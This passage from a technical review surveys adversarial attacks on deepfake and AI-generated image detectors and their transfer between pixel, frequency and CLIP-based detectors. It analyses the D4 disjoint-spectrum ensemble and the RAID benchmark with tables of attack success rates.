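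### The test on fake faces

Jia and colleagues attacked 1,000 fake faces from DFDC, a dataset made for a deepfake detection contest, and 560 frames from FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated videos. They tested five detectors. EfficientNet-b4, ResNet-50 and Xception are image networks that take pixels as input, while F3-Net and LRL also use frequency information. The success rate is the share of fakes that a detector flagged before the attack and accepted afterwards.

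With white-box access, the pixel-only attack PGD fooled F3-Net on 98% of the DFDC faces and LRL on all of them. Adding DCT steps raised success against these two detectors by less than two percentage points on either dataset. The gain was larger against the pixel detectors, at 2 to 19 points, but PGD alone had fooled them only 60% to 85% of the time. That is low for an attack with full access and a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A better-tuned pixel-only attack might have achieved much of the same gain.

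DCT steps made a much bigger difference to transfer. The table shows success rates on FaceForensics++ for attacks computed on ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | EfficientNet-b4 (transfer) | Xception (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 60.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Frequencies only | 29.3% | 14.5% | 15.9% |
| Sum of both changes | 61.2% | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| Alternating steps | 65.4% | 41.4% | 49.6% |

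All three detectors in this comparison take pixels as input, so the gain is in transfer between network designs, not between feature domains. The gain also depended on which network was the surrogate. Alternating attacks computed on Xception fooled EfficientNet only 1.5% of the time and ResNet-50 8.5%.

Some attacks did transfer to detectors from the other domain. Those computed on ResNet-50 fooled LRL on 44% of the DFDC faces and 58% of the FaceForensics++ frames, but F3-Net on only 13% and 7%. Jia and colleagues give no pixel-only results here, so it is unclear whether the DCT steps helped these attacks transfer. When they restricted the DCT steps to low, middle or high frequencies, transfer to the other pixel detectors fell by at most about five points. The benefit therefore probably comes from varying the steps, not from erasing a trace at particular frequencies.

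### Randomly altered spectra

Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to AI-generated images of all kinds in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*. Their attack, FPBA, adds a pixel gradient to a frequency gradient. It computes the frequency gradient by randomly strengthening and weakening the picture's DCT coefficients and averaging the gradients from several versions. Detectors rely on different frequencies, so these random changes imitate an attack on many detectors when the attacker has only one, the surrogate. FPBA also attaches several small classifiers to the surrogate and averages over them.

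Across Diao and colleagues' main tests, with a budget of 8/255, FPBA succeeded 99.6% of the time with white-box access and 50.5% in transfer. These rates count both fakes that pass as real and real images that the detector flags as fake. An attack that made every image look real would therefore score only 50% on a balanced set, although every fake would escape detection. For some targets, Diao and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately, in a table of attacks that used CNNSpot as the surrogate. CNNSpot is the detector by Wang and colleagues that Carlini and Farid had attacked.

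| Target | What it relies on | Fakes that pass as real | Real images flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GramNet | Texture | 99.2% | 76.4% |
| FreqNet | Frequencies | 88.4% | 5.8% |
| LGrad | Gradients of a pretrained network | 85.8% | 14.6% |
| UnivFD | CLIP features | 1.7% | 31.5% |

The combined success rate for FreqNet is 47%, which does not show that the detector missed most of the fakes. UnivFD still caught nearly all the fakes it had caught before.

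In a test of FPBA's parts, pixel gradients alone fooled the frequency-based detector Spec 27.1% of the time, frequency gradients alone 36.7%, and both together 47.9%. This suggests that both domains contribute, but the pixel-only figures match those of a basic attack, I-FGSM, in the main results. PGD, which differs from I-FGSM only in starting from a random point, fooled Spec 48.6% of the time without any frequency step. FPBA's average transfer rate across the frequency-based detectors was 43.1%, slightly below PGD's. Diao and colleagues think this is because these detectors rely on very few frequencies, which leaves less gradient information to use.

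A later attack had a similarly small advantage. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, used pixel and frequency changes to find which internal features of UnivFD matter most, and then attacked those features. The altered images lowered the average accuracy of each of five other detectors to between 38% and 55%, though three of them had been only 59% to 68% accurate before the attack. A related pixel-only attack lowered accuracy to within three percentage points of these results on every detector.

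### Making fakes resemble photographs

An attacker can also cover several domains by removing the traces that detectors rely on. In *StealthDiffusion* (Zhou, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker passes a fake through the image generator Stable Diffusion and adjusts its compressed description of the image until a surrogate detector classifies the result as real. A modified decoder then turns this description back into a picture. Zhou and colleagues trained the decoder to produce images whose noise residuals have a frequency spectrum close to that of genuine photographs.

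On 800 generated images, StealthDiffusion attacks computed on a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled four detectors of different designs 87% to 98% of the time. PGD, which does no spectral matching, fooled them 81% to 96% of the time. The fifth detector, UniDetection, was harder to fool: StealthDiffusion succeeded 61% of the time and PGD 37%. With three other surrogates, StealthDiffusion fooled it only 19% to 46% of the time. UniDetection is another name for the CLIP-based UnivFD, which also resisted FPBA best.

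The spectral repair was only partial, reducing the distance between the spectra of fake and genuine images by about a quarter, from 0.0281 to 0.0212. The new decoder improved transfer by 10 to 21 percentage points when Zhou and colleagues added it to a simple pixel attack, but by only 2 to 4 points when they added it to one that already adjusted the compressed description.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency Bias Matters*, suggest why such a repair can also fool pixel detectors. They trained image networks on real and GAN-made faces, then repeated the training with the high frequencies removed. Two of the networks, ResNet-18 and Xception, became worse at recognising familiar fakes but better at recognising fakes from another GAN and fakes altered by compression, noise or a simple attack. In the first training, both had apparently learned to rely on high-frequency differences, even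 though their input was pixels.

Liu and colleagues then built an attack that needs no access to a detector. It rescales a fake's high frequencies to match those of similar real photographs, then passes the result through a network trained to reconstruct real faces. The altered fakes evaded all seven ordinary detectors in their test, three that used only pixels and four that used frequency information. This supports the suspicion raised by Goebel and Manjunath's high-frequency attack that detectors in different domains partly rely on the same fine detail, so removing it weakens them all.

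### Five detectors, two sets of faces

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, measured how well attacks transfer among five detectors of deepfaked faces. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, three ways in which an attacker's surrogate model can differ from the target. Xception, UCF and RECCE work mainly on pixels. SRM adds noise residuals to the pixel input, and SPSL adds the phase spectrum, which records how the picture's component waves align.

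All five detectors were trained on FaceForensics++. Serrano and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 9/255 to attack images from that dataset and from Celeb-DF, which contains a different kind of face swap. They measured success as the share of attacked images that the detector misclassified.

| Surrogate and test images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
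| Other detector, FaceForensics++ | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Same detector, Celeb-DF | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Other detector, Celeb-DF | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

PGD's 89.8% is an average over 20 surrogate-target pairings, 14 of which involve SRM or SPSL. Even if PGD had always succeeded in the six pairings between the three pixel detectors, it would still average at least 85% on the other 14. Noise residuals and phase therefore gave little protection against transfer here. But SRM and SPSL also use pixels, so the result doesn't show how well a detector that uses only residuals or phase would resist transfer.

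The Celeb-DF figures are harder to interpret. Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need the defender's data, but all their surrogates were trained on the same dataset as the targets, and only the test images changed. The detectors were also less accurate on Celeb-DF before any attack, with an average AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.95 on FaceForensics++, so the attacks probably didn't cause all of the errors.

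Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) found much less transfer on average in a larger study, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors of fake faces that differed in network design, earlier training and type of fake. They counted only fakes that the target had caught before the attack. Two strong attacks with a budget of 8/255 transferred 7.2% and 19.5% of the time. Depending on the attack, a shared network design or shared training data could add about 20 percentage points to the transfer rate. This probably explains part of the difference from the DUMB study, where all the detectors had the same training data.

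However, an attacker with many surrogates can do much better than these averages. When Mamede and colleagues chose the most successful altered version of each fake, the success rate rose to 64.5%, even though no surrogate had the target's network design or its complete set of training fakes. This is the best case for the attacker, because it relies on knowing afterwards which version worked.

### Training on attacked images

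Serrano and colleagues also tested adversarial training by retraining each detector on a mix of 80% clean and 20% attacked images. Before retraining, the average success rate of the three attacks on FaceForensics++ was 85.7% when the surrogate and target were the same detector and 68.7% when they differed. After retraining on images from all three attacks, generated using all five detectors, these rates fell to 5.2% and 6.2%. The average AUROC on clean images fell only from 95.4% to 94.3%.

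But the test attacks were generated using the original detectors, so the low success rates show only that retraining protects against old attacks. It may not protect against new attacks generated using the retrained detectors. Retraining also didn't help on Celeb-DF, where the corresponding success rates rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.3% and from 55.8% to 57.0%.

Standard adversarial training, which generates new attacks against the detector throughout training, can fail more seriously. Diao and colleagues found that it reduced CNNSpot to chance accuracy on clean images. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar failures in four types of detector, although the same kind of training worked for telling dogs from cats. In one case, UnivFD kept 95.5% accuracy on clean images, but PGD still fooled it every time.

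### From single verdicts to a fused one

None of these studies combined the detectors' verdicts, but the DUMB results limit what a combination could achieve. On FaceForensics++, a PGD attack failed on 0.4% of images against its own surrogate and on an average of 10.2% against each of the other four detectors. All five detectors would misclassify 59% of the images if no two of these failures fell on the same image, and close to 90% if the failures overlapped as much as possible. If the rates for fakes were similar to these averages, the at-least-one rule would therefore miss most attacked fakes, even though the attacker computed the change on only one detector.

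Jia and colleagues attacked pairs of pixel detectors together. On FaceForensics++, their attack fooled EfficientNet 82.0% of the time and ResNet-50 64.4%, almost the same rates as when they attacked each network alone, so the second pixel detector added almost no protection.

Diao and colleagues used two groups of three surrogates, and including a frequency detector made a large difference. Both groups contained CNNSpot and ViT, which take pixels as input. The third surrogate was MobileNet, also a pixel detector, in one group and the DCT-based detector of Frank and colleagues in the other. ENS and SVRE are two existing methods for attacking several networks together.

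| Method and third surrogate | CNNSpot fooled | ViT fooled | Third surrogate fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS, MobileNet | 57.3% | 77.9% | 92.8% |
| ENS, DCT detector | 9.7% | 20.6% | 72.9% |
| SVRE, MobileNet | 77.7% | 70.1% | 97.8% |
| SVRE, DCT detector | 22.6% | 24.0% | 87.0% |

The attacker had full access to all three surrogates, yet adding the DCT detector protected the two pixel detectors. Diao and colleagues suspect that averaging the outputs of such different detectors weakens the attack. This is the best evidence in these studies that a second domain hinders the attacker, but the attacks were not very strong. A basic momentum attack, similar to ENS, fooled CNNSpot only 52% of the time even when it targeted CNNSpot alone, while FPBA succeeded 99% of the time. Diao and colleagues attribute such failures to masked gradients. A fairer test would attack the highest of the three scores,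 as He and colleagues did in 2017, and use random starts.

UnivFD's resistance to FPBA also suggests that it would be useful to combine with CNNSpot. Under the at-least-one rule, UnivFD would have caught about 98% of the altered fakes that it had recognised before the attack. This protection depends on the attacker not targeting UnivFD. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues attacked CNNSpot, UnivFD, FreqNet and a detector of local pixel correlations one at a time, StealthDiffusion reduced each detector's accuracy to below 2%, and PGD reduced it to 0.3% or less.

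## D4: four detectors on separate parts of the frequency spectrum

Most of the detectors in those studies worked at least partly on pixels, so one change to the pixels could mislead several of them. Hooda and colleagues removed this overlap in D4 (Disjoint Diffusion Deepfake Detection), which they posted in 2022 and published in 2024. D4 is designed to detect images made by diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. It converts each image to DCT coefficients and divides them among four neural networks without overlap. All four networks work in one feature domain, but D4 is still a useful test of the case for fusing several domains because the networks share no input.

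### Dividing the spectrum

Dividing the spectrum among detectors only makes sense if a network can recognise fakes from a fraction of it. To check this, Hooda and colleagues trained a small network on random subsets of the frequency coefficients. It still detected fakes well with about 6% of the coefficients, whereas small subsets of pixels were not enough.

This works because generators leave traces throughout the spectrum, like the grid-like pattern that Frank and colleagues found. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection* (2022), an early version of the D4 paper, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues detected GAN-made faces almost perfectly using only 3% of the frequency coefficients. Other tasks lack this redundancy. As the researchers removed coefficients from CIFAR-10 photographs, a similar network became steadily worse at naming the objects. D4 therefore depends on a property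 of current fakes, and the researchers warn that it may not work against future generators that avoid these traces.

An attacker would concentrate on the weakest network, so all four should be about equally hard to fool. Hooda and colleagues first measured how much an attack exploits each coefficient. They attacked a detector f that uses the full spectrum and calculated a value called saliency,

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\nabla f(x+\delta)_i \cdot \delta_i\bigr],$$

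where δ is the change the attack makes to image x, and i is the number of the coefficient. A coefficient has a high saliency if the attack changes it a lot and the detector reacts strongly to it. They then ranked the coefficients by saliency and dealt them out in turn, like cards. With eight coefficients, the first network would get numbers 1 and 5 in the ranking, the next 2 and 6, and so on. Each network receives the whole spectrum with the other networks' coefficients set to zero.

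In the early version, the coefficients with the lowest saliency were mostly those that form the generator's grid pattern. If one network had received most of these, the other three would have been easy to evade. Dividing the coefficients randomly also helped, but less than dealing them out by saliency.

All four networks are ResNet-50s. Hooda and colleagues trained each one separately on attacked images, and D4 combines their outputs by voting. Checking an image takes 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.6 for a single network.

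### Counting the directions that fool every network

Because the networks share no coefficients, their gradients are exactly at right angles. Let $T_i$ be the rows of the DCT matrix that belong to network i, and $h_i$ the gradient of its loss with respect to its own coefficients. By the chain rule, the gradient in pixels is $T_i^{\top}h_i$, so for two networks

$$(T_i^{\top}h_i)^{\top}(T_j^{\top}h_j) = h_i^{\top}\,T_iT_j^{\top}\,h_j = 0,$$

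since different rows of the DCT matrix are perpendicular. This holds for every image, whereas Dabouei and colleagues had to train their networks towards it and achieved it only approximately.

Hooda and colleagues used this to work out how much of the space around an image contains changes that fool a classifier. They built on a measure from *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which is the number of mutually perpendicular changes, all within the budget, that fool a classifier. The higher the number, the more likely it is that the same change can fool two classifiers. For one network that reads handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found 44 such changes on average, and 25 of these also fooled a second network.

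For small changes, a change δ fools a detector if $\delta \cdot g \ge \gamma$, where g is the gradient of the loss and γ is the increase in loss needed to flip the verdict. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of g along perpendicular directions add up to at most $\|g\|^2$. Every direction that works with an L2 budget of ε uses up at least $(\gamma/\varepsilon)^2$ of this total, so the maximum number of directions is

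$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma^2} \right\rfloor,$$

provided that the image has at least that many colour values. With a budget of 10 and a gradient length and margin of 1, each direction uses up at least 0.01 of a total of 1, which leaves room for 100.

For n networks with separate inputs under the at-least-one rule, the lemma by Hooda and colleagues gives

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2\sum_j \|g_j\|^2}{\bigl(\sum_j \gamma_j\bigr)^2} \right\rfloor.$$

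With four networks like the one above, the sum in the numerator is 4 and the squared sum in the denominator is 16, so the number of directions falls from 100 to 25. In general, n equal networks reduce the count by a factor of n. The earlier example of fooling detectors jointly gives the same number, because fooling four equal detectors at right angles takes a change of size 2, and $(10/2)^2$ is 25.

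The formula is exact only when the networks are equal. The proof adds up the conditions for all the networks, and a change can satisfy the sum without fooling every network. Suppose two networks each have a margin of 1, and their gradients have lengths 2 and 0.5. With a budget of 10, the formula allows 106 directions, although the second network alone allows only 25. For L-infinity budgets, Hooda and colleagues derive a reduction by a factor of n², or 16 for four networks. But that proof assumes the networks' gradients are non-zero in separate places. This is true for the frequency coefficients but not for the pixels, which are what the budget limits.

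The lemma compares the group with one of its members, which receives only a quarter of the spectrum. It doesn't show that four networks are harder to fool than one network that receives all of it. The same formula gives the count for a single detector whose score is the average of the four, so in this approximation a full-spectrum network that used all the evidence evenly would be just as hard to fool as D4. Any advantage D4 has over a real full-spectrum network must come from training. A full-spectrum network can learn to rely on a few fragile coefficients, while each network in D4 has only its own share of the spectrum to use. Hooda and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results.

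### Why fewer directions matter less to a white-box attacker

An attacker who sees only verdicts has to find a successful change by trial and error, so the search needs more queries if fewer directions lead to success. A white-box attacker can calculate a good direction from the gradients and needs only one such direction to exist. In the example there are still 25, and the best one requires a change of size 2, where the limit is 10.

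The separate inputs simplify a white-box attack. Changing one network's coefficients has no effect on the other three, so the attacker can fool each network separately and add the four changes together. If each takes an L2 change of size a, the sum has size 2a. Apart from rounding and the limits on pixel values, this holds exactly at any distance from the original image, not just where the gradient is accurate. Fooling D4 therefore takes at most twice the L2 change needed to fool its hardest member.

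### Six attacks with 50,000 queries

Hooda and colleagues tested D4 against attackers who can submit images but see only the verdict. They argue this is realistic because commercial detection services usually hide their networks behind a website or programming interface. Each attack could use up to 50,000 queries per image, which they estimate would cost $50 to $75 on a commercial platform. That is 100 times as many queries as Mavali and colleagues allowed when they found query attacks relatively ineffective.

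The L2 budget was 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals changing every colour value by about 6.6 levels out of 255, far more than Carlini and Farid needed to defeat single detectors to which they had full access.

Hooda and colleagues compared D4 with two earlier groups of detectors. *EnsembleDet* (Dutta, Pandey and Bilgaiyan, 2021) combines networks to detect fakes altered by two basic gradient attacks. Hooda and colleagues rebuilt it with EfficientNet, Xception and ResNet-50. ARDD, by Khan and colleagues, combines VGG16, InceptionV3 and Xception. Both rely on different network designs to learn different features, but all their networks take the same pixels as input. ARDD-AT, a later variant, uses three other designs and trains them on attacked fakes.

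The table shows results for bedroom images made by LDM, a diffusion model. Average precision (AP) measures detection without an attack. It is the share of flagged images that are fake, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Guessing gives 50% if half the images are fake. The rows below AP show the attack success rate (ASR), the share of 100 fakes that each attack got classified as real within the budget.

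| Measure | D4 | One full-spectrum network | EnsembleDet | ARDD | ARDD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP without attack | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR of SurFree | 28% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| ASR of HSJA | 3% | 11% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| ASR of QEBA | 2% | 53% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| ASR of Triangle | 0% | 51% | 77% | 99% | 18% |
| ASR of Boundary | 8% | 6% | 100% | 90% | 19% |
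| ASR of SignOPT | 8% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 43% |

Five of the six attacks fooled EnsembleDet every time, and four did the same to ARDD. This agrees with the 2017 finding by He and colleagues that combining defences does not by itself make them strong. Different network designs gave almost no protection when the networks shared an input.

The fairest comparison for D4 is the full-spectrum network, which has the same design and the same training on attacked images. SurFree, which searches at random without estimating gradients, fooled the full-spectrum network 93% of the time and D4 28% of the time. That gap is much too large to be chance, even with 100 images. Dividing the spectrum also helped greatly against QEBA and Triangle. It made no clear difference against Boundary and SignOPT, because the full-spectrum network already resisted them.

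An attacker can also try all six methods on the same fake. The six success rates against D4 add up to 49%, so this attacker would get between 28% and 49% of the fakes past D4, depending on how often different attacks succeed on the same fakes.

D4 also did well on images from two other diffusion models after training on them. For DDIM, the highest attack success rate fell from 99% against a single network to 15% against D4. For PNDM, it fell from 100% to zero. The zero for all six attacks may mean that no change within the budget fools D4, or that the searches got stuck before finding one. Testing with no limit on the size of the change would help to tell these apart.

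When Hooda and colleagues tested the bedroom-trained detectors on faces from the same three generators, SurFree still succeeded at most 28% of the time. But on DDIM faces, D4's average precision without an attack was 78%, compared with 98% for the single network.

D4's average precision fell from 93% to 78% with added noise and to 83% with JPEG compression, both ordinary kinds of processing. It fell only to 92% under an attack that removes peaks from the spectrum, probably because the four networks also use many other coefficients.

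These tests leave out transfer attacks, which need no queries to the target. Serrano and colleagues think attacks that need many queries are often impractical, since a real service may not allow that many.

### The same division with different networks

Hooda and colleagues also tested D4 with three networks. The attack succeeded 33% of the time when all three were ResNet-50, and 99% of the time when two of them were replaced with VGG16 and InceptionV3. Against a version of D4 with four VGG16 networks, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, so VGG16 is not unusually weak.

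The gradients were at right angles in both three-network versions, because that depends only on how the coefficients are divided, so right angles alone can't explain D4's resistance. Hooda and colleagues suggest that their saliency ranking, computed on ResNet-50, doesn't suit other designs. If so, the networks may have been unequal, and the lemma's guaranteed reduction is largest when they are nearly identical.

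This is a problem for fusion across feature domains because detectors based on noise residuals, compression traces and CLIP features usually differ in both design and strength. They have no common set of coefficients that an analyst could divide among them to make them equal.

### Adding a pixel detector

D4 was trained only on diffusion images, so it recognises GAN images poorly. Hooda and colleagues therefore used the at-least-one rule to combine it with CNNDet, another name for CNNSpot, the pixel detector trained only on ProGAN images. This test comes closer to fusion across domains because one detector uses pixels and the other uses frequencies. The table gives average precision without an attack and the attack success rate for bedroom pictures.

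| Generator | AP, CNNDet | AP, D4 | AP, both | ASR, CNNDet | ASR, D4 | ASR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 62% | 93% | 93% | not given | 28% | 28% |
| DDIM | 68% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 9% | 9% |
| PNDM | 64% | 79% | 79% | 100% | 19% | 19% |
| StyleGAN | 95% | 67% | 80% | 100% | 14% | 54% |
| ProGAN | 100% | 59% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 63% |
| Diff-StyleGAN2 | 100% | 67% | 94% | 100% | 11% | 67% |

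On ProGAN images, the combination of D4 and CNNDet matched CNNDet's perfect average precision, but attacks on it succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 28% against D4 alone. Adding CNNDet can't make any particular fake easier to hide, so the rate is probably higher because it covers only fakes that the system flagged before the attack. The combination also flags fakes that D4 misses and CNNDet catches, and an attacker can hide all of those by fooling CNNDet.

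Suppose the combination flags 100 ProGAN fakes, of which D4 flags 51 and only CNNDet flags the other 49. The attacker hides all 49 and 28% of the 51, or about 14, for the observed total of 63. The combination still catches 37, as many as D4 would have caught alone. Hooda and colleagues don't report how many fakes each detector flagged, and these numbers assume that CNNDet doesn't make the fakes that both flag any harder to hide. If it does, CNNDet alone must have flagged even more of the 100.

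The combination therefore helps against people who post fakes without trying to evade detection, but adds little or nothing against people who attack it. A detector can resist attacks only on files it would otherwise flag. The same limit applied to the JPEG splices that only the ghost tool could detect. To resist attacks using the ProGAN fakes that D4 misses, the analyst would need a second detector that recognises them and is hard to fool.

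D4's own figure of 28% on ProGAN images is also less impressive than it looks, because its average precision there was only 59%, not far above guessing. A detector that flagged every image as fake would have an attack success rate of zero, but it couldn't tell fake images from genuine ones.

Fusion also lowered average precision on some images. On StyleGAN images the combination reached 80%, compared with 95% for CNNDet alone. For ProGAN faces, Hooda and colleagues report a drop from 97% to 83%. This is probably because D4 gives high scores to some genuine images, and under the at-least-one rule a low score from CNNDet can't offset them. Attacks on the ProGAN faces succeeded 64% of the time against the combination and 68% against D4 alone, but with 100 images that difference is too small to mean much.

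### Attacks with full access

The published paper on D4 leaves defence against white-box attacks to future work, but early drafts, which tested GAN images, included such attacks. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection*, the four-network version kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, while other defences fell below 20%. When the researchers allowed 1,000 steps at a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 61% and the other defences fell to zero.

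Accuracy also depended heavily on the attack's budget. On images from StarGAN, which edits features such as hairstyle in photographs of faces, a 50-step attack left accuracy at 99.6% with a budget of 4/255 but reduced it to 0.1% with 8/255.

Another draft describes an attack designed for groups of networks. An ordinary PGD attack follows the gradient of the average loss, so a network with a much longer gradient than the others can dominate the search. To prevent this, Hooda and colleagues scaled every network's gradient to the same length before averaging. In this draft, they divided the coefficients at random and averaged the networks' scores. The table shows the share of attacked images that the networks still classified correctly.

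| Number of networks | PGD, 500 steps, budget 1/255 | Balanced attack, 500 steps, budget 1/255 | Balanced attack, 100 steps, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (full spectrum) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 51.9% | 23.4% | 27.6% |
| Four | 87.9% | 26.5% | 79.0% |
| Eight | 55.3% | 1.2% | 60.0% |

Balancing the gradients cut the four-network group's accuracy from 87.9% to 26.5% without a larger budget. It reduced accuracy to almost zero for eight networks, even though no colour value changed by more than one level. Adding networks beyond four made the group weaker against this attack, perhaps because each network saw too little of the spectrum.

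The last column can't be a true measure of robustness. Any change allowed under a budget of 1/255 is also allowed under 8/255, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't rise with the larger budget. The 79.0% and 60.0% figures show only that 100 steps were too few. A similar problem may affect the 61% in the other draft, since the attacks there apparently didn't balance the gradients.

An analyst might instead keep the division of the coefficients secret, similar to what Chen and colleagues did with their feature subsets. In the early version, changes computed on an ordinary full-spectrum network never fooled the four-network detector with budgets up to 16/255. To imitate a better-informed attacker, Hooda and colleagues computed attacks on one group of networks and tried them on other groups of the same size with different random divisions. With a budget of 1/255, groups of two networks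 stayed at least 93% accurate, but groups of eight were at most 38% accurate.

Hooda and colleagues explain that finer divisions make the groups more alike. If every network got a single coefficient, all groups would have the same division. Secrecy therefore worked best with few networks, although using many is better according to the lemma.

No one appears to have published an attack on D4 since then, but work on other detectors suggests that attackers with full access are still a serious problem. *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) tests SpInShield, a video detector designed to resist changes to the frequencies at which a video varies over time. SpInShield's performance fell from 93.3% to 66.0% when an attacker with full access optimised such changes separately for each video.

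## RAID: how far attacks carry from one kind of detector to another

An attacker who can neither inspect nor query a fused system has to compute the attack on other detectors and hope that it transfers. If attacks rarely transferred between different kinds of detector, fusion would stop most such attackers. This seemed plausible in 2020, when Verdoliva wrote in her survey that noise computed to fool one forensic network apparently "does not transfer to different architectures" trained for the same task, although it does in object recognition. She thought forensic networks probably differed because the noise occupies the same high frequencies as the main forensic traces.

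### The studies behind the 2020 view

Verdoliva cited two 2018 studies whose results were more mixed than her summary. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, Barni, Kallas and colleagues attacked networks that detect resizing and median filtering. For resizing, changes computed on one network fooled a network of another design less than 2% of the time. For median filtering, most attacks also failed to transfer, but a stronger one succeeded 82% of the time and left visible artefacts in smooth areas. They tentatively concluded that attacks generally don't transfer in image forensics, and called for more tests.

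In the other study, *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors*, Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2018) found that how well an attack transferred depended on how the image had been manipulated. They changed each pixel by one brightness level to fool a small network that begins with high-pass filters, then ran other detectors on the altered images. The table shows the share of manipulated images that two of these detectors still caught. Before the attack, both had caught at least 98.5%.

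| Manipulation | Detector of residual co-occurrences | Xception (raw pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong blurring | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| JPEG compression | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Enlarging by half | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Median filtering (7 by 7) | 99.2% | 26.6% |

Of these eight results, only the 99.2% for median filtering fits the view that attacks don't transfer. In the other seven, a barely measurable change computed on one network also defeated a detector with a different design. In the first column, that detector doesn't use a neural network.

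In the same year, Li and colleagues further weakened the 2020 view that attacks transfer poorly, by pushing their attacks well past the surrogate's threshold. This raised transfer between resizing detectors from 0–2% to 52–84%, in addition to the gains for median filtering described earlier, but it required larger changes to the images.

### Seven detectors and what they examine

RAID tests newer detectors, which look for wholly machine-made images instead of single editing steps. Eddoubi and colleagues chose seven:

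| Detector | What it examines |
|---|---|
| CNNSpot | Pixels, with a standard image network |
| Corvi | Pixels, with a similar network that skips the early shrinking step and so keeps more fine detail |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt | Pixels, with training that uses copies of images reconstructed by a diffusion model |
| Cavia | Patches of 9 by 9 pixels |
| UnivFD | The final features of CLIP |
| Koutlis | Features from CLIP's intermediate layers as well |
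| DRCT-CLIP | CLIP features, with the same reconstruction training as DRCT-ConvNeXt |

RAID's seven detectors cover a wider range of designs than the 60 that Mamede and colleagues tested, which were all standard image networks trained on faces. RAID is therefore the fuller test of transfer between kinds of detector, but it includes only two of the four feature domains, since none of its detectors takes DCT coefficients or noise residuals as input. The attack needs gradients, so Eddoubi and colleagues could only use detectors that supply them.

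The published versions of most detectors did poorly on the test images, so the researchers retrained CNNSpot, Corvi, Cavia and UnivFD on similar ones. They then attacked 5,000 images: 1,000 photographs and 1,000 pictures from each of four text-to-image generators. They used ten-step PGD to make fakes look real and real images look fake.

In RAID, the attack success rate (ASR) is the relative drop in AUROC:

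$$\text{ASR} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}}}$$

If an attack lowers a detector's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.26, the ASR is 73.5%. This is the relative drop in AUROC, not the share of fakes that escape detection. A detector that starts with an AUROC near 1 falls to chance at an ASR of about 50%, and one that starts at 0.70 does so at 29%.

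The measure can overstate the threat from a forger, who can't alter the genuine photographs that other people post. Suppose a detector scores real images at 0.2 and fakes at 0.8, and the attack moves the real images to 0.6 and the fakes to 0.4. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0. If the attacker had altered only the fakes, they would still score above the real images, at 0.4 against 0.2, and the AUROC would stay at 1.

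The ASR can also understate an attack. If the same noise lowers the scores of fakes to 0.45 and of real images to 0.05, every fake still scores above every real image, so the ASR is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies every fake as real. Eddoubi and colleagues left accuracy out of the attack results because they had not calibrated the thresholds for their data.

### Attacks computed on one detector

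The table gives the ASR in percent at a budget of 16/255. Each row is the detector used to compute the attack, and each column is the detector tested, so the diagonal shows white-box results. The last row gives results for attacks computed jointly on the six other detectors.

| Attack computed on | CNNSpot | Corvi | DRCT-ConvNeXt | Cavia | UnivFD | Koutlis | DRCT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
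| CNNSpot | 100 | 93.3 | 65.9 | 56.5 | 7.3 | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| Corvi | 99.3 | 100 | 90.8 | 59.4 | 9.9 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt | 3.6 | 7.7 | 96.9 | 34.5 | 3.4 | 26.9 | 17.0 |
| Cavia | 4.2 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 100 | 4.3 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| UnivFD | 5.5 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 28.6 | 100 | 92.4 | 95.3 |
| Koutlis | 3.8 | 4.4 | 52.4 | 31.8 | 77.6 | 93.7 | 89.3 |
| DRCT-CLIP | 4.3 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 27.8 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 100 |
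| The other six jointly | 73.5 | 87.0 | 78.2 | 54.7 | 86.5 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Attacks on any of the three CLIP-based detectors lowered the AUROC of the other two by at least 77.6%, but lowered the AUROC of CNNSpot and Corvi by at most 5.5%. Doubling the perturbation budget to 32/255 raised that maximum only to 8.5%. CNNSpot and Corvi were almost equally vulnerable to attacks on each other, and attacks on them had little effect on UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP.

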